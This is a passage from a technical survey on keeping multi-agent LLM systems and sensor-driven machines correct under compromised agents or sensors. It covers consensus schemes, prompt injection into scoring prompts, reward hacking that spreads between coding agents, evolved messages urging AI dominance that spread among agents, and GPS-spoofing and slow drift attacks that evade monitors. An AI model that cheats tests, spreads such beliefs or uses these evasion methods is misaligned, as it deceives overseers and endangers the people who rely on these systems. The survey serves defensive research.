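Whether the agents reach agreement depends on who is linked to whom. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with $r$ or more neighbours outside that group. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience* (2022) reports that a $(2F+1)$-robust network is always enough for agreement, even if compromised agents tell different neighbours different things, while some $2F$-robust networks fail. Five agents that are all linked to each other form a 3-robust network, which is enough for $F = 1$. *Robustness of Information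 Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (2011) shows that the network must be at least $(F+1)$-robust.

Agents can fail to agree even when each has many links to others. Suppose ten controllers form two groups of five, and each controller is linked to the rest of its own group and to one controller in the other. One group reads 20 degrees and the other 30. Each controller receives only one value from the other group, discards it as extreme and keeps its own value. The two groups never agree, even if no controller is compromised.

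### Discarding the worst answers instead

Text has no largest or smallest value, so agents that exchange written answers need another way to decide what to discard. Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), from *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, has the receiver judge each answer. Every agent first answers the question alone and gives its own answer a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be correct. In each round it then does the following:

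1. It sends its answer to its neighbours and receives theirs.
2. It scores each neighbour's answer, using a prompt that tells the model to solve the problem independently first.
3. Among the answers that score below its own, it discards the lowest, up to $F$ of them.
4. It writes a new answer after reading the remaining ones with their scores, and may keep its old answer.

With seven agents and six rounds, this takes 91 model calls per question.

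If an honest agent has at most $F$ compromised neighbours, every answer it keeps scores at least as well as the worst answer from a reliable agent. But the receiving agent assigns these scores itself, so in SAC a false answer survives if the receiver scores it well. The classical rule discards both the highest and lowest values, so a compromised value has to appear moderate to survive.

SAC also has a weaker network requirement, $(F+1)$-robustness, which ensures that every agent still hears from at least one other agent after discarding and that the network doesn't split into isolated pieces. It doesn't provide the classical guarantee that the honest agents will agree on a value within their starting range. With $F = 3$, seven fully linked agents meet SAC's condition, while $(2F+1)$-robustness would take 13.

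The tests covered mathematics and commonsense questions, with seven agents on three kinds of network. Most groups had four agents running a stronger model, two running a weaker one and one adversary. In a smaller test of 30 mathematics problems with nine agents, the majority of honest agents reached the right answer on 87% to 90% of the problems.

### Letting agents state their own confidence

The comparison method in those tests was CP-WBFT, which Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, designed to give more say to more confident agents. Each agent produces an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. It then switches to a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. Finally, the group picks the answer $r$ whose supporters have the highest average confidence:

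$$\arg\max_r \; \frac{1}{|A_r|}\sum_{i \in A_r} C_i,$$

where $A_r$ is the set of agents supporting $r$ and $C_i$ is agent $i$'s confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

If agents report their own confidence, one of them can capture the group. Suppose four agents say the bridge is shut, each with confidence 0.9, and the compromised one says it is open with confidence 1. The four honest agents switch to "open" in the first stage. Even if they didn't, "open" would win the second stage by 1 to 0.9. Each agent chooses its own weight here, whereas log-odds weights at least come from a record that somebody else keeps.

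Zheng and colleagues report that CP-WBFT works even when six of seven agents (85.7%) are malicious, which would far exceed the classical limits. A majority vote among seven agents can tolerate at most three compromised ones. Agreement by unsigned messages requires $3f+1$ agents to tolerate $f$ compromised ones, so seven agents can tolerate only two.

The "malicious" agents, however, were weaker language models that followed the protocol and tried to answer correctly. In one set of tests, the honest agent was GPT-4o-mini and the other six were GPT-3.5-turbo. On mathematics, the seven agents' average accuracy before any discussion was between 59% and 70%, so even if the honest agent got everything right, the malicious ones must have been right at least half the time. Each task also had only ten questions, chosen because strong models tended to do well on them and weak models badly.

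The best results came from a second version, which uses a small classifier to read each model's internal activity instead of asking the agents how confident they are. The classifier was trained on examples of right and wrong answers and was 84% to 95% accurate. In tests where only one of the seven agents started with the right answer, the group chose correctly on all ten questions in every network. With self-reported confidence, it got only two to four of the ten safety questions right. The classical proofs don't assume that the generals have such a classifier. A firm that runs all seven agents itself could use one, but an attacker who controls another firm's agent would just report a high confidence score.

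The 85.7% figure doesn't overturn the classical limits, which allow for faulty agents that do anything. Six compromised agents could run the same model as the honest one and defend a false answer just as confidently.

SAC tested what happens when an adversary claims a confidence of 1. These results are for fully linked networks. The last two columns give the percentage of questions on which most honest agents ended up with the right answer.

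| Questions (stronger model) | Adversaries among seven agents | Stronger agents' accuracy before discussion | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems (GPT-4o-mini) | 1 | 81 | 49 | 78 |
| Commonsense, 30 questions (GPT-5) | 1 | 83 | 17 | 83 |
| MATH-500 (Qwen3-4B) | 1 | 68 | 47 | 75 |
| AIME 2025 (Qwen3-4B-Thinking) | 1 | 74 | 0 | 77 |
| HMMT-25 (GPT-5.6-sol) | 3 | 100 | 10 | 93 |

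SAC prevents the collapse, but in most rows the group does about as well as one of its stronger agents would have done alone, and in the last row it does worse. There, all four honest agents started with the right answer to every problem, so a plain vote on the first answers would have been right every time, four to three. After six rounds of discussion, the group got some of the problems wrong.

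The adversary was also weak. It sent a weaker model's answer to a different question, and a receiver that can solve the problem should have little trouble giving that a low score. A persuasive wrong answer would be a harder test. The receiver also can't work out some answers for itself, such as whether a bridge is open, so its scores in those cases can reflect only how plausible each message sounds.

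SAC also lacks isolation. An agent scores all its neighbours' answers in a single prompt, so a message containing an injected instruction could raise its own score and lower the others. Scoring each answer in a separate call would stop the message from lowering the other scores, but it could still raise its own, and the agent would need more model calls.

### Separating the agents that answer from the agents that judge

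In some earlier schemes, a leader proposes an answer and the other agents accept or reject it. A compromised leader can waste the other agents' time, and a mediocre proposal can win because enough agents have no better answer. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) removes the leader. Worker agents answer the question in parallel without talking to each other. Evaluator agents then score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. A signed broadcast protocol prevents a compromised agent from sending different versions of its message to different evaluators.

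Each answer now has several lists of five scores, some of them possibly dishonest. The scheme combines them with the geometric median, the point $z$ with the smallest total distance to all the lists $A^k$:

$$\arg\min_z \sum_k \|z - A^k\|.$$

The distances are not squared, so each list pulls on the result equally however far away it is, and an evaluator gains no influence by being more extreme. This is why this rule, like the ordinary median, doesn't break down while most evaluators are honest.

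In one test, eight honest evaluators judged ten answers while Jo and Park added dishonest evaluators one at a time. The dishonest ones gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to the rest. The scheme still chose a correct answer with six dishonest evaluators, but it chose the bad one with seven, even though honest evaluators were still a majority, eight of 15. A breakdown point only keeps the scores within bounds, and those bounds are wide when honest evaluators disagree. In this test, the honest evaluators' totals for one worker's answer ranged from 21 to 75 out of 100. Jo and Park acknowledge that such differences make the median easier to manipulate.

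The bad answer was also easy to recognise, because it contained advertisements and altered numbers. The evaluators were worse at telling ordinary right answers from wrong ones, and in the same example they ranked one wrong answer above two correct ones. The scheme answered 71 of 100 exam questions correctly, compared with 64 and 50 for simulated versions of the leader-based schemes.

Keeping the workers apart stops one from misleading another, but each evaluator reads all the answers in one prompt. A single compromised worker could therefore put an instruction in its answer that reaches every evaluator, and taking the median offers no protection if most evaluators follow it.

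### Failing to agree without an attacker

All these schemes leave at least some of the bookkeeping to ordinary code. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested what happens when language models have to agree by themselves. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to settle on any one of the starting numbers. A run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop.

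With no attacker, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement. The rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16. Most failed groups ran out of time, and few settled on a wrong number. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Both are small by current standards, so a stronger model might do much better.

Qwen3-14B agents agreed in 75.4% of runs when the prompt didn't mention malicious agents, but in only 59.1% when it warned that there might be some, even though none were present. Adding malicious agents to a group of eight honest ones lowered the success rate further, again mainly by preventing agreement. When a decision requires agreement, an attacker who can't choose the outcome may still be able to block it.

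Without attackers, a few lines of code would solve the task in one round, for example by having every agent adopt the lowest starting number. A designer should therefore use models to produce the reports and a program to do the counting.

### When one compromised agent becomes several

Every threshold so far assumes a limit on how many agents are compromised. The thresholds still apply to language-model agents, but the number that matters is how many are compromised when the votes are cast. Compromise can spread while the system runs, so a designer can't assume that this is the number the attacker started with. Chu argues that this spread makes the classical guarantees inapplicable to language-model agents, which slightly overstates the problem.

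The most extensive evidence of such spread concerns cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming task in which one test expected a wrong result, so correct code would fail it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to get around the test, and to report the problem if they couldn't finish.

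GPT-5.6 Luna broke this rule 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record showed a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Nobody had to plant the first cheat, because 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

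Cheating can spread between agents even when a reviewer catches it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then read one of these cheats also cheated. An agent can still learn from a rejected submission how to pass the test. Vaid suggests removing rejected cheats from the record, but has not tested whether this works.

To study how cheating spreads in larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours. Each network included one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Influence may not explain all of this gap, because a problem that is easy to cheat on produces both more cheaters and more cheating neighbours. A few agents also cheated before any neighbour had. But the controlled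 comparisons in smaller teams leave little doubt that agents copy each other.

Warnings worked if they came early. When the cheat had no label, one cheater in the record led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the team's chat cut this to 12, and two cut it to 2. In another experiment, where the record already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

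These agents were copying a shortcut that helped them finish their own task, so an attacker's false claim might spread less easily. Still, copying can quickly erase a safe margin. Suppose nine agents vote, one is compromised, and the other eight read its message first. If each adopts its answer with probability 0.44, independently of the others, the attacker gets a majority about half the time. If they had voted before reading the message, the attacker would have had one vote in nine.

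*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied deliberate spread. The researchers used a language model to evolve messages that would persuade agents to adopt a belief and pass it on. They then gave the best messages to one member of a six-agent programming team. That member could only send messages. An agent counted as infected if its own memory file came to promote the belief. A message about protecting whales spread even among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, some of which started planning a whale-sound project. A message urging AI dominance over humans spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents but not among Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 agents. A short warning in the agents' instructions prevented almost all infections, but an attacker could evolve new messages against agents that carry the warning.

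Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of agents in which bad behaviour seems to have spread through a message board. It adds that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the apparent spread may partly reflect which agents found the board.

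### Which links to inspect and which to cut

A firm can't inspect every message, since each check takes time and sometimes blocks a good one. MESA, the method from Li and colleagues, ranks the links between agents without using data from any attacks. It combines a link's position in the network with how much the group's accuracy falls when the link is missing or carries only filler.

To test the ranking, Li and colleagues replaced the messages on one link at a time with relevant but false information. In simulated customer service, the 10% of links that MESA ranked highest accounted for 34% of the successful attacks, compared with 16% for a random 10% of links and 40% for the best possible choice. They then put a detector on some of the links to look for claims that the receiver's other evidence didn't support.

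| Links inspected | Attacks prevented | Accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| The fifth ranked highest by MESA | 32.2% | 93.3% |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% |

MESA therefore gets nearly all of the detector's benefit with a fifth of the coverage. But the detector misses two thirds of attacks even when it reads every message, which no ranking of links can fix. An attacker who knows which links the detector covers can use the others, and in the worst networks such an attacker succeeded 97% of the time. Choosing the inspected links at random from the four most important lowered informed attackers' success rate from 58% to 48% across three sparse networks.

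The shape of the network strongly affected how often these attacks succeeded. False information on one link succeeded about 35% of the time when the agents worked in a chain and about 10% when every agent was linked to every other. In a chain, the agent that receives a message has nothing to compare it with. When all the agents debated the same question, false information succeeded at most 7% of the time.

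This seems to be a reason to add links, but extra links also give a persuasive message more ways to spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried a second layout in which the infected agent could reach only one other agent, which could reach the rest. Far fewer agents adopted the belief, because it usually failed to spread from that agent to the rest. However, the messages had evolved in the fully linked team, so an attacker who knew the second layout might evolve messages that spread better in it.

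Zhang, Fata and Sundaram show that both effects depend on the same kind of network property. If an agent adopts an idea only once two of its neighbours hold it, an idea that starts in one group of the ten-controller network can never reach the other, because each agent has only one link across. The two groups could not agree on a temperature for the same reason. If one neighbour is enough, as it was for many of Vaid's agents, the idea can cross any link.

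For a question like whether the bridge is open, the haulage firm can avoid the dilemma by having each agent report to a counting program before it reads anything from the others. The firm then has many reports to compare, and the agents have no way to infect each other. A team of agents writing software can't work this way, because they need each other's code. The team has to decide which agents may read which others' work, and keep anything an agent has read from outside the team away from the agents whose mistakes would do the most harm.

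## Corrupted sensors in machines that act on their readings

A sensor usually reports a number, which leaves no room for an injected instruction. But a false number can still determine what a machine does, as two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed. Both involved a false reading from a faulty sensor, not an attack.

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher up, and in some conditions they tend to push the nose up. Boeing therefore added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make the aircraft handle like the older models. MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too steep, the wing loses lift. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS acted on only one. When that sensor reported too high an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal part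 of the tail to push the nose down.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed soon after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A misaligned sensor gave a falsely high angle reading, so MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots struggled to gain height. A falsely high reading also set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The sensor was only part of the cause. Bellamy (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators made 89 findings about the first crash, some about pilot training and poor oversight of the aircraft's certification. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that they listed nine contributing factors, including the decision to make MCAS rely on a single sensor.

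Boeing originally meant MCAS to respond to a high angle combined with the unusual g-forces of an extreme manoeuvre. It later extended MCAS to slower flight, where g-forces are normal, so the angle sensor alone could trigger it. MCAS could also move the tail four times as far as the first safety analysis had stated, which made the action that one sensor could trigger more dangerous.

The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and activates only if they agree, according to the Boeing statement in Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*. It also activates only once in response to a false reading, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. The comparison protects against one bad sensor, and the other two changes limit the damage if both are wrong.

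When the two sensors disagree, the software can't determine which is wrong, so it leaves MCAS off. That is acceptable because American and European regulators later judged the aircraft would have been stable enough without MCAS. One bad sensor can still disable MCAS but can no longer cause it to push the nose down.

### Comparing sensors that measure different things

Three angle sensors would let the software outvote a false one, as with the greenhouse thermometers. But many machines carry sensors that measure different things, such as position and speed, so their readings can't be compared directly. Secure state estimation compares them using a model of how the machine moves.

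Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, describe the machine with two equations:

$$x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), \qquad y(t) = Cx(t) + a(t).$$

The state $x$ is a list of numbers that describes the machine at one moment, such as its position and speed. The matrix $A$ describes how the state changes on its own from one step to the next, and $Bu(t)$ adds the effect of known commands. The matrix $C$ determines what each of the $p$ sensors measures, and $a(t)$ is whatever the attacker adds to the readings. The attacker can change the readings of at most $s$ sensors by any amount, but can't switch to different sensors later.

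A system is observable if its readings over several steps are enough to work out the state. It is *$s$-sparse observable* if it remains observable after any $s$ sensors are removed. Shoukry and Tabuada prove that, without noise, a program can always recover the true state despite $s$ corrupted sensors if and only if the system is $2s$-sparse observable.

Suppose a container hanging from a crane at the haulage firm's depot is swinging from side to side. Two cameras measure its position and a third sensor measures its speed. In suitable units, a quarter of a swing turns a position of $q$ and a speed of $v$ into a position of $v$ and a speed of $-q$. The container is really at position 3 with a speed of 4, and an attacker controls the second camera.

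| Sensor | Reading now | Reading a quarter-swing later | Position and speed now, according to this sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 and 4 |
| Camera 2 (compromised) | 5 | 1 | 5 and 1 |
| Speed sensor | 4 | −3 | 3 and 4 |

At any moment, the program has only two position readings, and they disagree. It can also use the model of the swing to work out a position from the speed sensor, which gives it a third value to compare. Any one of the three sensors is enough to recover the whole state over time, so the system is 2-sparse observable and can withstand one corrupted sensor.

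The proof that $2s$-sparse observability is enough is by contradiction. If two different states both fit the readings, each on the assumption that at most $s$ sensors are corrupted, then the two explanations together treat at most $2s$ sensors as corrupted. The remaining sensors are uncorrupted under both explanations, so they would have to give the same readings for two different states. But $2s$-sparse observability means that those sensors are enough to determine the state, so this is impossible.

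The condition is also necessary. Suppose state 1 and state 2 can't be distinguished once some set of $2s$ sensors is removed. Split that set into two groups of $s$, and let the first group report what it would in state 1 and the second what it would in state 2. Either state 1 is true and the second group is corrupted, or state 2 is true and the first group is corrupted. The readings are identical in both cases, as they were when the highway authority's page contradicted the roadside camera, so the true state can't be determined from them.

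The theorem also shows why counting sensors can mislead. In *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks*, Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2014) tested a program on a model of a small ground vehicle with a GPS receiver for position and two wheel sensors for speed. The attacker corrupted the wheel sensors one at a time, using random noise, a sudden error that then grew, and replayed earlier readings. The program identified the corrupted sensor and recovered the vehicle's position and speed.

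The attacker didn't touch the GPS, but if the GPS had been wrong by a constant 10 metres from the beginning, its readings would still have matched the wheel sensors perfectly. The wheel sensors show how far the vehicle has travelled, but not where it started. Removing the GPS therefore makes position unobservable, so this vehicle isn't even 1-sparse observable, although it has three sensors.

Shoukry and Tabuada point out that even with a model, recovery is impossible once half or more of the sensors are corrupted. Checking the condition can take a lot of computation, because a program has to test the removal of every set of $2s$ sensors. With 20 sensors, five of them corrupted ($s = 5$), there are 184,756 sets of ten to test.

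### Attacks hidden in noise

Real sensors are noisy, so two uncorrupted ones rarely agree exactly. In *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) therefore look for a group of sensors that are consistent with each other over time. If an attacker may control $k$ of the $p$ sensors, their program tries groups of $p-k$. For each group it runs a Kalman filter, which predicts the next state from the model and then moves its estimate part of the way towards each new reading. The program accepts the group if the readings differ from this estimate by no more than ordinary noise would explain.

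The accepted group may still include a corrupted sensor, but with high probability that sensor has added very little to the average error. An attacker can always make $k$ sensors useless, for example by having them report zero, so no method can guarantee a smaller error than the worst group of $p-k$ honest sensors would give. Mishra and colleagues prove that their method gets arbitrarily close to that limit, provided the system is $2k$-sparse observable and the program collects readings for long enough. The guarantee covers the average error over that period, so it may not help a vehicle that has to brake before the period ends.

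They also show that, as with voting, detecting a harmful attack is easier than recovering the truth, and requires only $k$-sparse observability.

A known limit on sensor noise also limits the error that a hidden attack can cause. Suppose a controller reads three thermometers, of which two are accurate to within 1 degree and one is compromised. The controller accepts any temperature within 1 degree of at least two readings. At least one of those readings comes from an accurate thermometer, so the accepted temperature is at most 2 degrees from the true one. For example, if the true temperature is 20 and an accurate thermometer reads 21, the attacker can report 23 and make 22 acceptable.

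Shoukry and colleagues extend this idea to moving systems and show that a hidden attack can increase the error to at most a fixed multiple of the noise. The multiple is large if the remaining sensors barely determine the state. The guarantee also requires knowing the noise limit in advance, since a program that accepts larger disagreements lets an attacker cause larger errors.

### How false GPS signals took over a car's position estimate

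Self-driving cars use Kalman filters to combine several estimates of their position. These estimates may come from GPS, inertial sensors that measure acceleration and turning, and lidar, which scans the surroundings with a laser so that the car can match the scan to a detailed map. Engineers generally believed that combining these sources would protect against false GPS signals, since GPS alone couldn't determine the result.

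A Kalman filter gives each reading a weight that depends on how uncertain the filter is. For a single number, such as the car's distance from the centre of its lane, the update is

$$\hat x_{\text{new}} = \hat x + \frac{P}{P+R}\,(z - \hat x),$$

where $\hat x$ is the current estimate, $z$ is the new reading, $P$ is the variance of the estimate and $R$ is the variance of the reading. The filter treats a reading as an outlier if $(z-\hat x)^2/(P+R)$ exceeds a threshold, usually 3.841.

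An attacker can shift the filter's position estimate further when that estimate is less certain. Suppose GPS readings are typically wrong by 10 centimetres, so $R = 0.01$ square metres. If $P$ is also 0.01, the filter accepts readings up to 28 centimetres from its estimate and moves halfway towards them, so one false reading can shift the estimate by 14 centimetres. If $P$ rises to 0.09, the filter accepts readings up to 62 centimetres away and moves nine tenths of the way, so one false reading can shift the estimate by 56 centimetres.

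Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, tested the filter from Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system. They searched for the most damaging sequence of ten false GPS readings. On a simulated drive with no sensor noise, this sequence moved the position estimate by at most 7.6 centimetres, because five lidar readings corrected it between each pair of GPS readings. On a recorded drive through Sunnyvale, California, the error stayed small most of the time but exceeded 2 metres in 14% of the ten-second periods they tried.

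In those periods the error grew exponentially. The false GPS readings pulled the position estimate so far from the truth that the filter's test for false readings began rejecting accurate lidar readings, and the filter stopped using them to correct its position. This tended to happen when the filter or the lidar was already uncertain, and ordinary sensor noise was enough to cause that uncertainty.

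An attacker in a following car can't see the filter's uncertainty, but can see whether the target car drifts. Shen and colleagues designed an attack, FusionRipper, that starts with a small false offset, waits for a drift that suggests the filter is uncertain, and then increases the offset quickly. The car leaves its lane because it steers to correct an error that doesn't exist.

An attack counted as a success when the error was large enough to take the car off the road or into oncoming traffic. The attacker had up to two minutes in most tests, and up to 90 seconds in practice runs used to choose the settings. The figures are percentages of starting points.

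| Attack | Off the road | Into oncoming traffic |
|---|---|---|
| FusionRipper, best settings for each of six drives | at least 97 | at least 91 |
| FusionRipper, settings chosen on other drives | 84.2 | 80.7 |
| Small constant offset only, one drive | 14.1 | 7.0 |
| Random false positions, one drive | 3.7 | 0.2 |

The second row is the fairest estimate of what an attacker could achieve, because the first uses the settings that turned out to work best. All these tests used recorded drives. Shen and colleagues also ran the complete Apollo system in a simulator, where the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another, but they didn't attack a real car. Apollo's was the only production filter they could obtain, so the success rates may not apply to other companies' cars.

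Better tuning would not fully solve this, and sparse observability helps explain why. Only GPS and lidar tell the car where it is on the map, since inertial sensors measure changes in its motion. Removing both leaves the position unobservable, so the car isn't 2-sparse observable. This means no way of combining these sensors can guarantee the right position when GPS or lidar is corrupted. Training a network to cope with noise in any single sensor, as Kim and Ghosh did, wouldn't supply the missing third source of position.

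Shen and colleagues suggest using a camera that tracks lane markings to detect when the car leaves its lane. Worn markings or a planned lane change could cause errors, and attackers can fool cameras too. The camera also can't show where the car is along the road, so even with perfect detection, a car could end up stopped in the middle of a motorway, unable to find the hard shoulder. The car can't simply switch off its position estimate, as an aircraft can switch off MCAS.

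### A physical law as an independent check

An attacker can change what a sensor reports without changing what the machine can physically do. The air in a large greenhouse can't warm by 20 degrees in a second, so a controller has reason to reject a reading that shows such a jump, even if it has only one thermometer.

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) applies this idea to an agent that schedules maintenance. A neural network uses recent sensor data to estimate how many operating cycles an engine has left. A language model then looks up the relevant procedure and writes a work order, which includes a decision to maintain the engine now, inspect it or do nothing. An attacker may plant text in the manuals, make small changes to the sensor data, or both.

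ConfGuard's first check relies on the fact that an engine's remaining life doesn't rise as it runs, and falls by at most one cycle for each cycle it runs. The network never estimates more than 125 cycles, so a new engine can stay at that figure for a while. The program keeps the last 30 estimates it accepted, subtracts the cycles that have passed since each one, and takes the median. If estimates from one, two and three cycles ago were 81, 83 and 82, they imply 80, 81 and 79 cycles now, with a median of 80. If a new estimate is too far above or below the median, the program sends it to a person and leaves it out of the history. The tolerance for a sudden fall was about 20 cycles, so in this example an estimate of 65 would pass and one of 30 would not.

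The second check compares the agent's decision with the one a fixed rule derives from the sensor data. Suppose the network estimates 70 remaining cycles, with a likely range of 42 to 98, and the rule calls for an inspection. A planted service bulletin persuades the agent to order immediate replacement while still reporting the 70 cycles correctly. A check on the reported number would find nothing wrong, but ConfGuard rejects the order because the range calls for an inspection. The agent gets one chance to correct its decision before the case goes to a person.

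The printed rule can't have produced the results. It calls for immediate maintenance only if the entire range is below 25 cycles. Since the range extends 27.9 cycles either side of the estimate, the estimate would have to be negative. The reported figures fit a rule that compares the bottom of the range with that threshold. A firm that copied the printed version would inspect engines that were about to fail instead of maintaining them immediately.

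#### Results against an attacker who knows the rule

The main tests used NASA's simulated data for 100 aircraft engines. Arunkumar and colleagues first considered an attacker who knows every threshold and can falsify one window of sensor data, moving the estimate by up to 65 cycles. Against a simpler monitor that only checks whether the estimate's range stays within fixed physical limits, this attacker could trigger needless maintenance in 52.9% of windows from healthy engines and prevent any action in 15.1% of windows from failing engines. With ConfGuard's physical rule, those rates fell to 4.6% and zero. ConfGuard sent 2.7% of unaltered windows to a person.

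Two other defences stopped most or all of a fixed attack, but an attacker who adapted to them succeeded in about half of healthy windows. The attack columns below show the percentage of healthy windows in which the attacker could cause a false alarm.

| Defence | Unaltered windows sent to a person (%) | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70.2 | not applicable |
| Training the network on attacks | not reported | 3.7 | 48.5 |
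| Statistical anomaly detector | 1.9 | 0.0 | 50.4 |
| ConfGuard's physical rule | 2.7 | 0.6 | 4.6 |

The anomaly detector checks whether the sensor data look unusual, but an attacker can find data that look normal and still produce a very different estimate. The physical rule limits the estimate itself, so a change that passes the rule can move the estimate only by a limited amount.

The firm can also choose how often the monitor should send data to a person. Arunkumar and colleagues set the tolerance by running the whole monitor on complete histories of undamaged data, and prove that it will then send, on average, at most a chosen share of a similar machine's windows to a person. A target of 5% requires at least 19 such histories, and 1% requires 99. They couldn't apply this guarantee to their one real machine, a compressed-air unit from the Porto metro, because its data covered only two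 failures. On that machine, the rule cut false alarms from 99.8% to 10.4% and missed failures from 50.0% to 18.3%, while sending 7.5% of unaltered windows to a person.

A separate test applied both checks to an agent built on Qwen3-14B. The figures are attack success rates in percent. The provenance monitor is a Progent-style policy on tool calls.

| Defence | Planted text, urgency | Planted text, other fields | False sensor data | Text and sensors together |
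|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model only | 29 | 18 | 54 | 67 |
| Provenance monitor | 29 | 0 | 54 | 67 |
| Physical rule only | 26 | 16 | 8 | 9 |
| Decision check only | 0 | 18 | 88 | 88 |
| Both ConfGuard checks | 0 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Both checks and provenance monitor | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

When used alone, the decision check made the sensor attack more successful, because it forces the agent to follow whatever the sensor data imply, even when the data are false. Without the check, the model had cautiously ordered an inspection, which happened to be safe, in 102 of 300 attacked cases.

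Arunkumar and colleagues acknowledge that the zeros for urgency follow from the design, since the check rejects any decision that differs from the rule. The model contributes nothing useful to that decision, and it broke the rule on 41% of ordinary queries. Ordinary code could set the urgency, and the model could write the rest of the work order.

#### Slow attacks, other fields and forced escalation

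A patient attacker can get past the physical rule by changing the estimate gradually. Every accepted estimate joins the history, so the median falls along with the attacker's estimates. A healthy engine can seem to need immediate maintenance after as few as four windows. In the worst case that Arunkumar and colleagues modelled, this attacker caused false alarms in 63.8% of healthy windows, and the monitor flagged none of the engines before the first harmful decision. The attacker also hid 22.1% of impending failures, the same share as with no monitor.

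FusionRipper exploited a similar weakness in the car's filter, which compared each reading with an estimate that earlier false readings had already shifted. A reference that the attacker can't write to is better. When the monitor updated its reference only at inspections, held every 25 cycles, false alarms fell from 63.8% to 48.0%. With inspections every 50 cycles, they rose to 65.5% because the reference was out of date by then.

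Replacing a part really does increase an engine's remaining life, so the program has to start a new history after each repair. Anyone who can forge a repair record could then make a worn engine look new, so the program would need a trustworthy way to confirm that the work took place.

ConfGuard protects only the urgency of a work order, so planted text could still change the part number, the technician's qualifications or the date in 16% of cases. The provenance monitor stopped these attacks, but the combined system sent 24% of the affected queries to a person.

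An attacker who only wants to cause disruption can trigger the monitor instead of evading it. Arunkumar and colleagues made the sensor data break the physical rule, which forced the agent to refer 96.1% of its decisions to a person. They estimate that this would cost \$43 per decision in staff time, compared with \$6.90 in total when nobody is attacking. The attack is easy to notice, and a sudden rise in referrals across many machines would be good evidence of it. A firm could limit the number of referrals, but it would still have to decide what the agent does after reaching the limit. If the agent goes back to acting on the suspect readings, the attacker can choose its decisions again, and if it stops making decisions, nobody schedules the maintenance.

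## When several sources fail together

Comparing sources protects an agent only if the sources are unlikely to be wrong at the same time. When each of the haulage firm's five sources independently had a 0.1 chance of being compromised, an attacker had a 0.0086 chance of gaining a majority. Suppose each source still has a 0.1 chance of being compromised, but half of that chance comes from a single event that hits all five, such as a break-in at a company that hosts all their servers.

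The shared event has a probability of 0.05. If it doesn't happen, each source has a separate chance $q$ of being compromised, which must bring its total risk to 0.1:

$$0.05 + 0.95q = 0.1 \;\Rightarrow\; q \approx 0.053.$$

The attacker gains a majority if the shared event happens, or if it doesn't and at least three sources fall separately:

$$0.05 + 0.95\big[10q^3(1-q)^2 + 5q^4(1-q) + q^5\big] \approx 0.051.$$

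This is six times the independent figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared event.

| Sources | Chance of losing the majority, independent risks | Chance of losing the majority, half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.058 |
| 5 | 0.0086 | 0.051 |
| 7 | 0.0027 | 0.050 |

Going from five sources to seven cuts the risk from independent failures by two thirds, but it hardly changes the risk when failures share a cause, which cannot fall below 0.05 however many sources vote. If only a tenth of each source's risk came from the shared event, the chance of losing the majority would still be 0.016, about twice what it would be if the sources failed independently.

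### The effective number of sources

Statisticians describe this loss by asking how many independent sources would be as good as the ones available. If $n$ sources have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big).$$

Independent sources would give $\sigma^2/n$, so the effective number is

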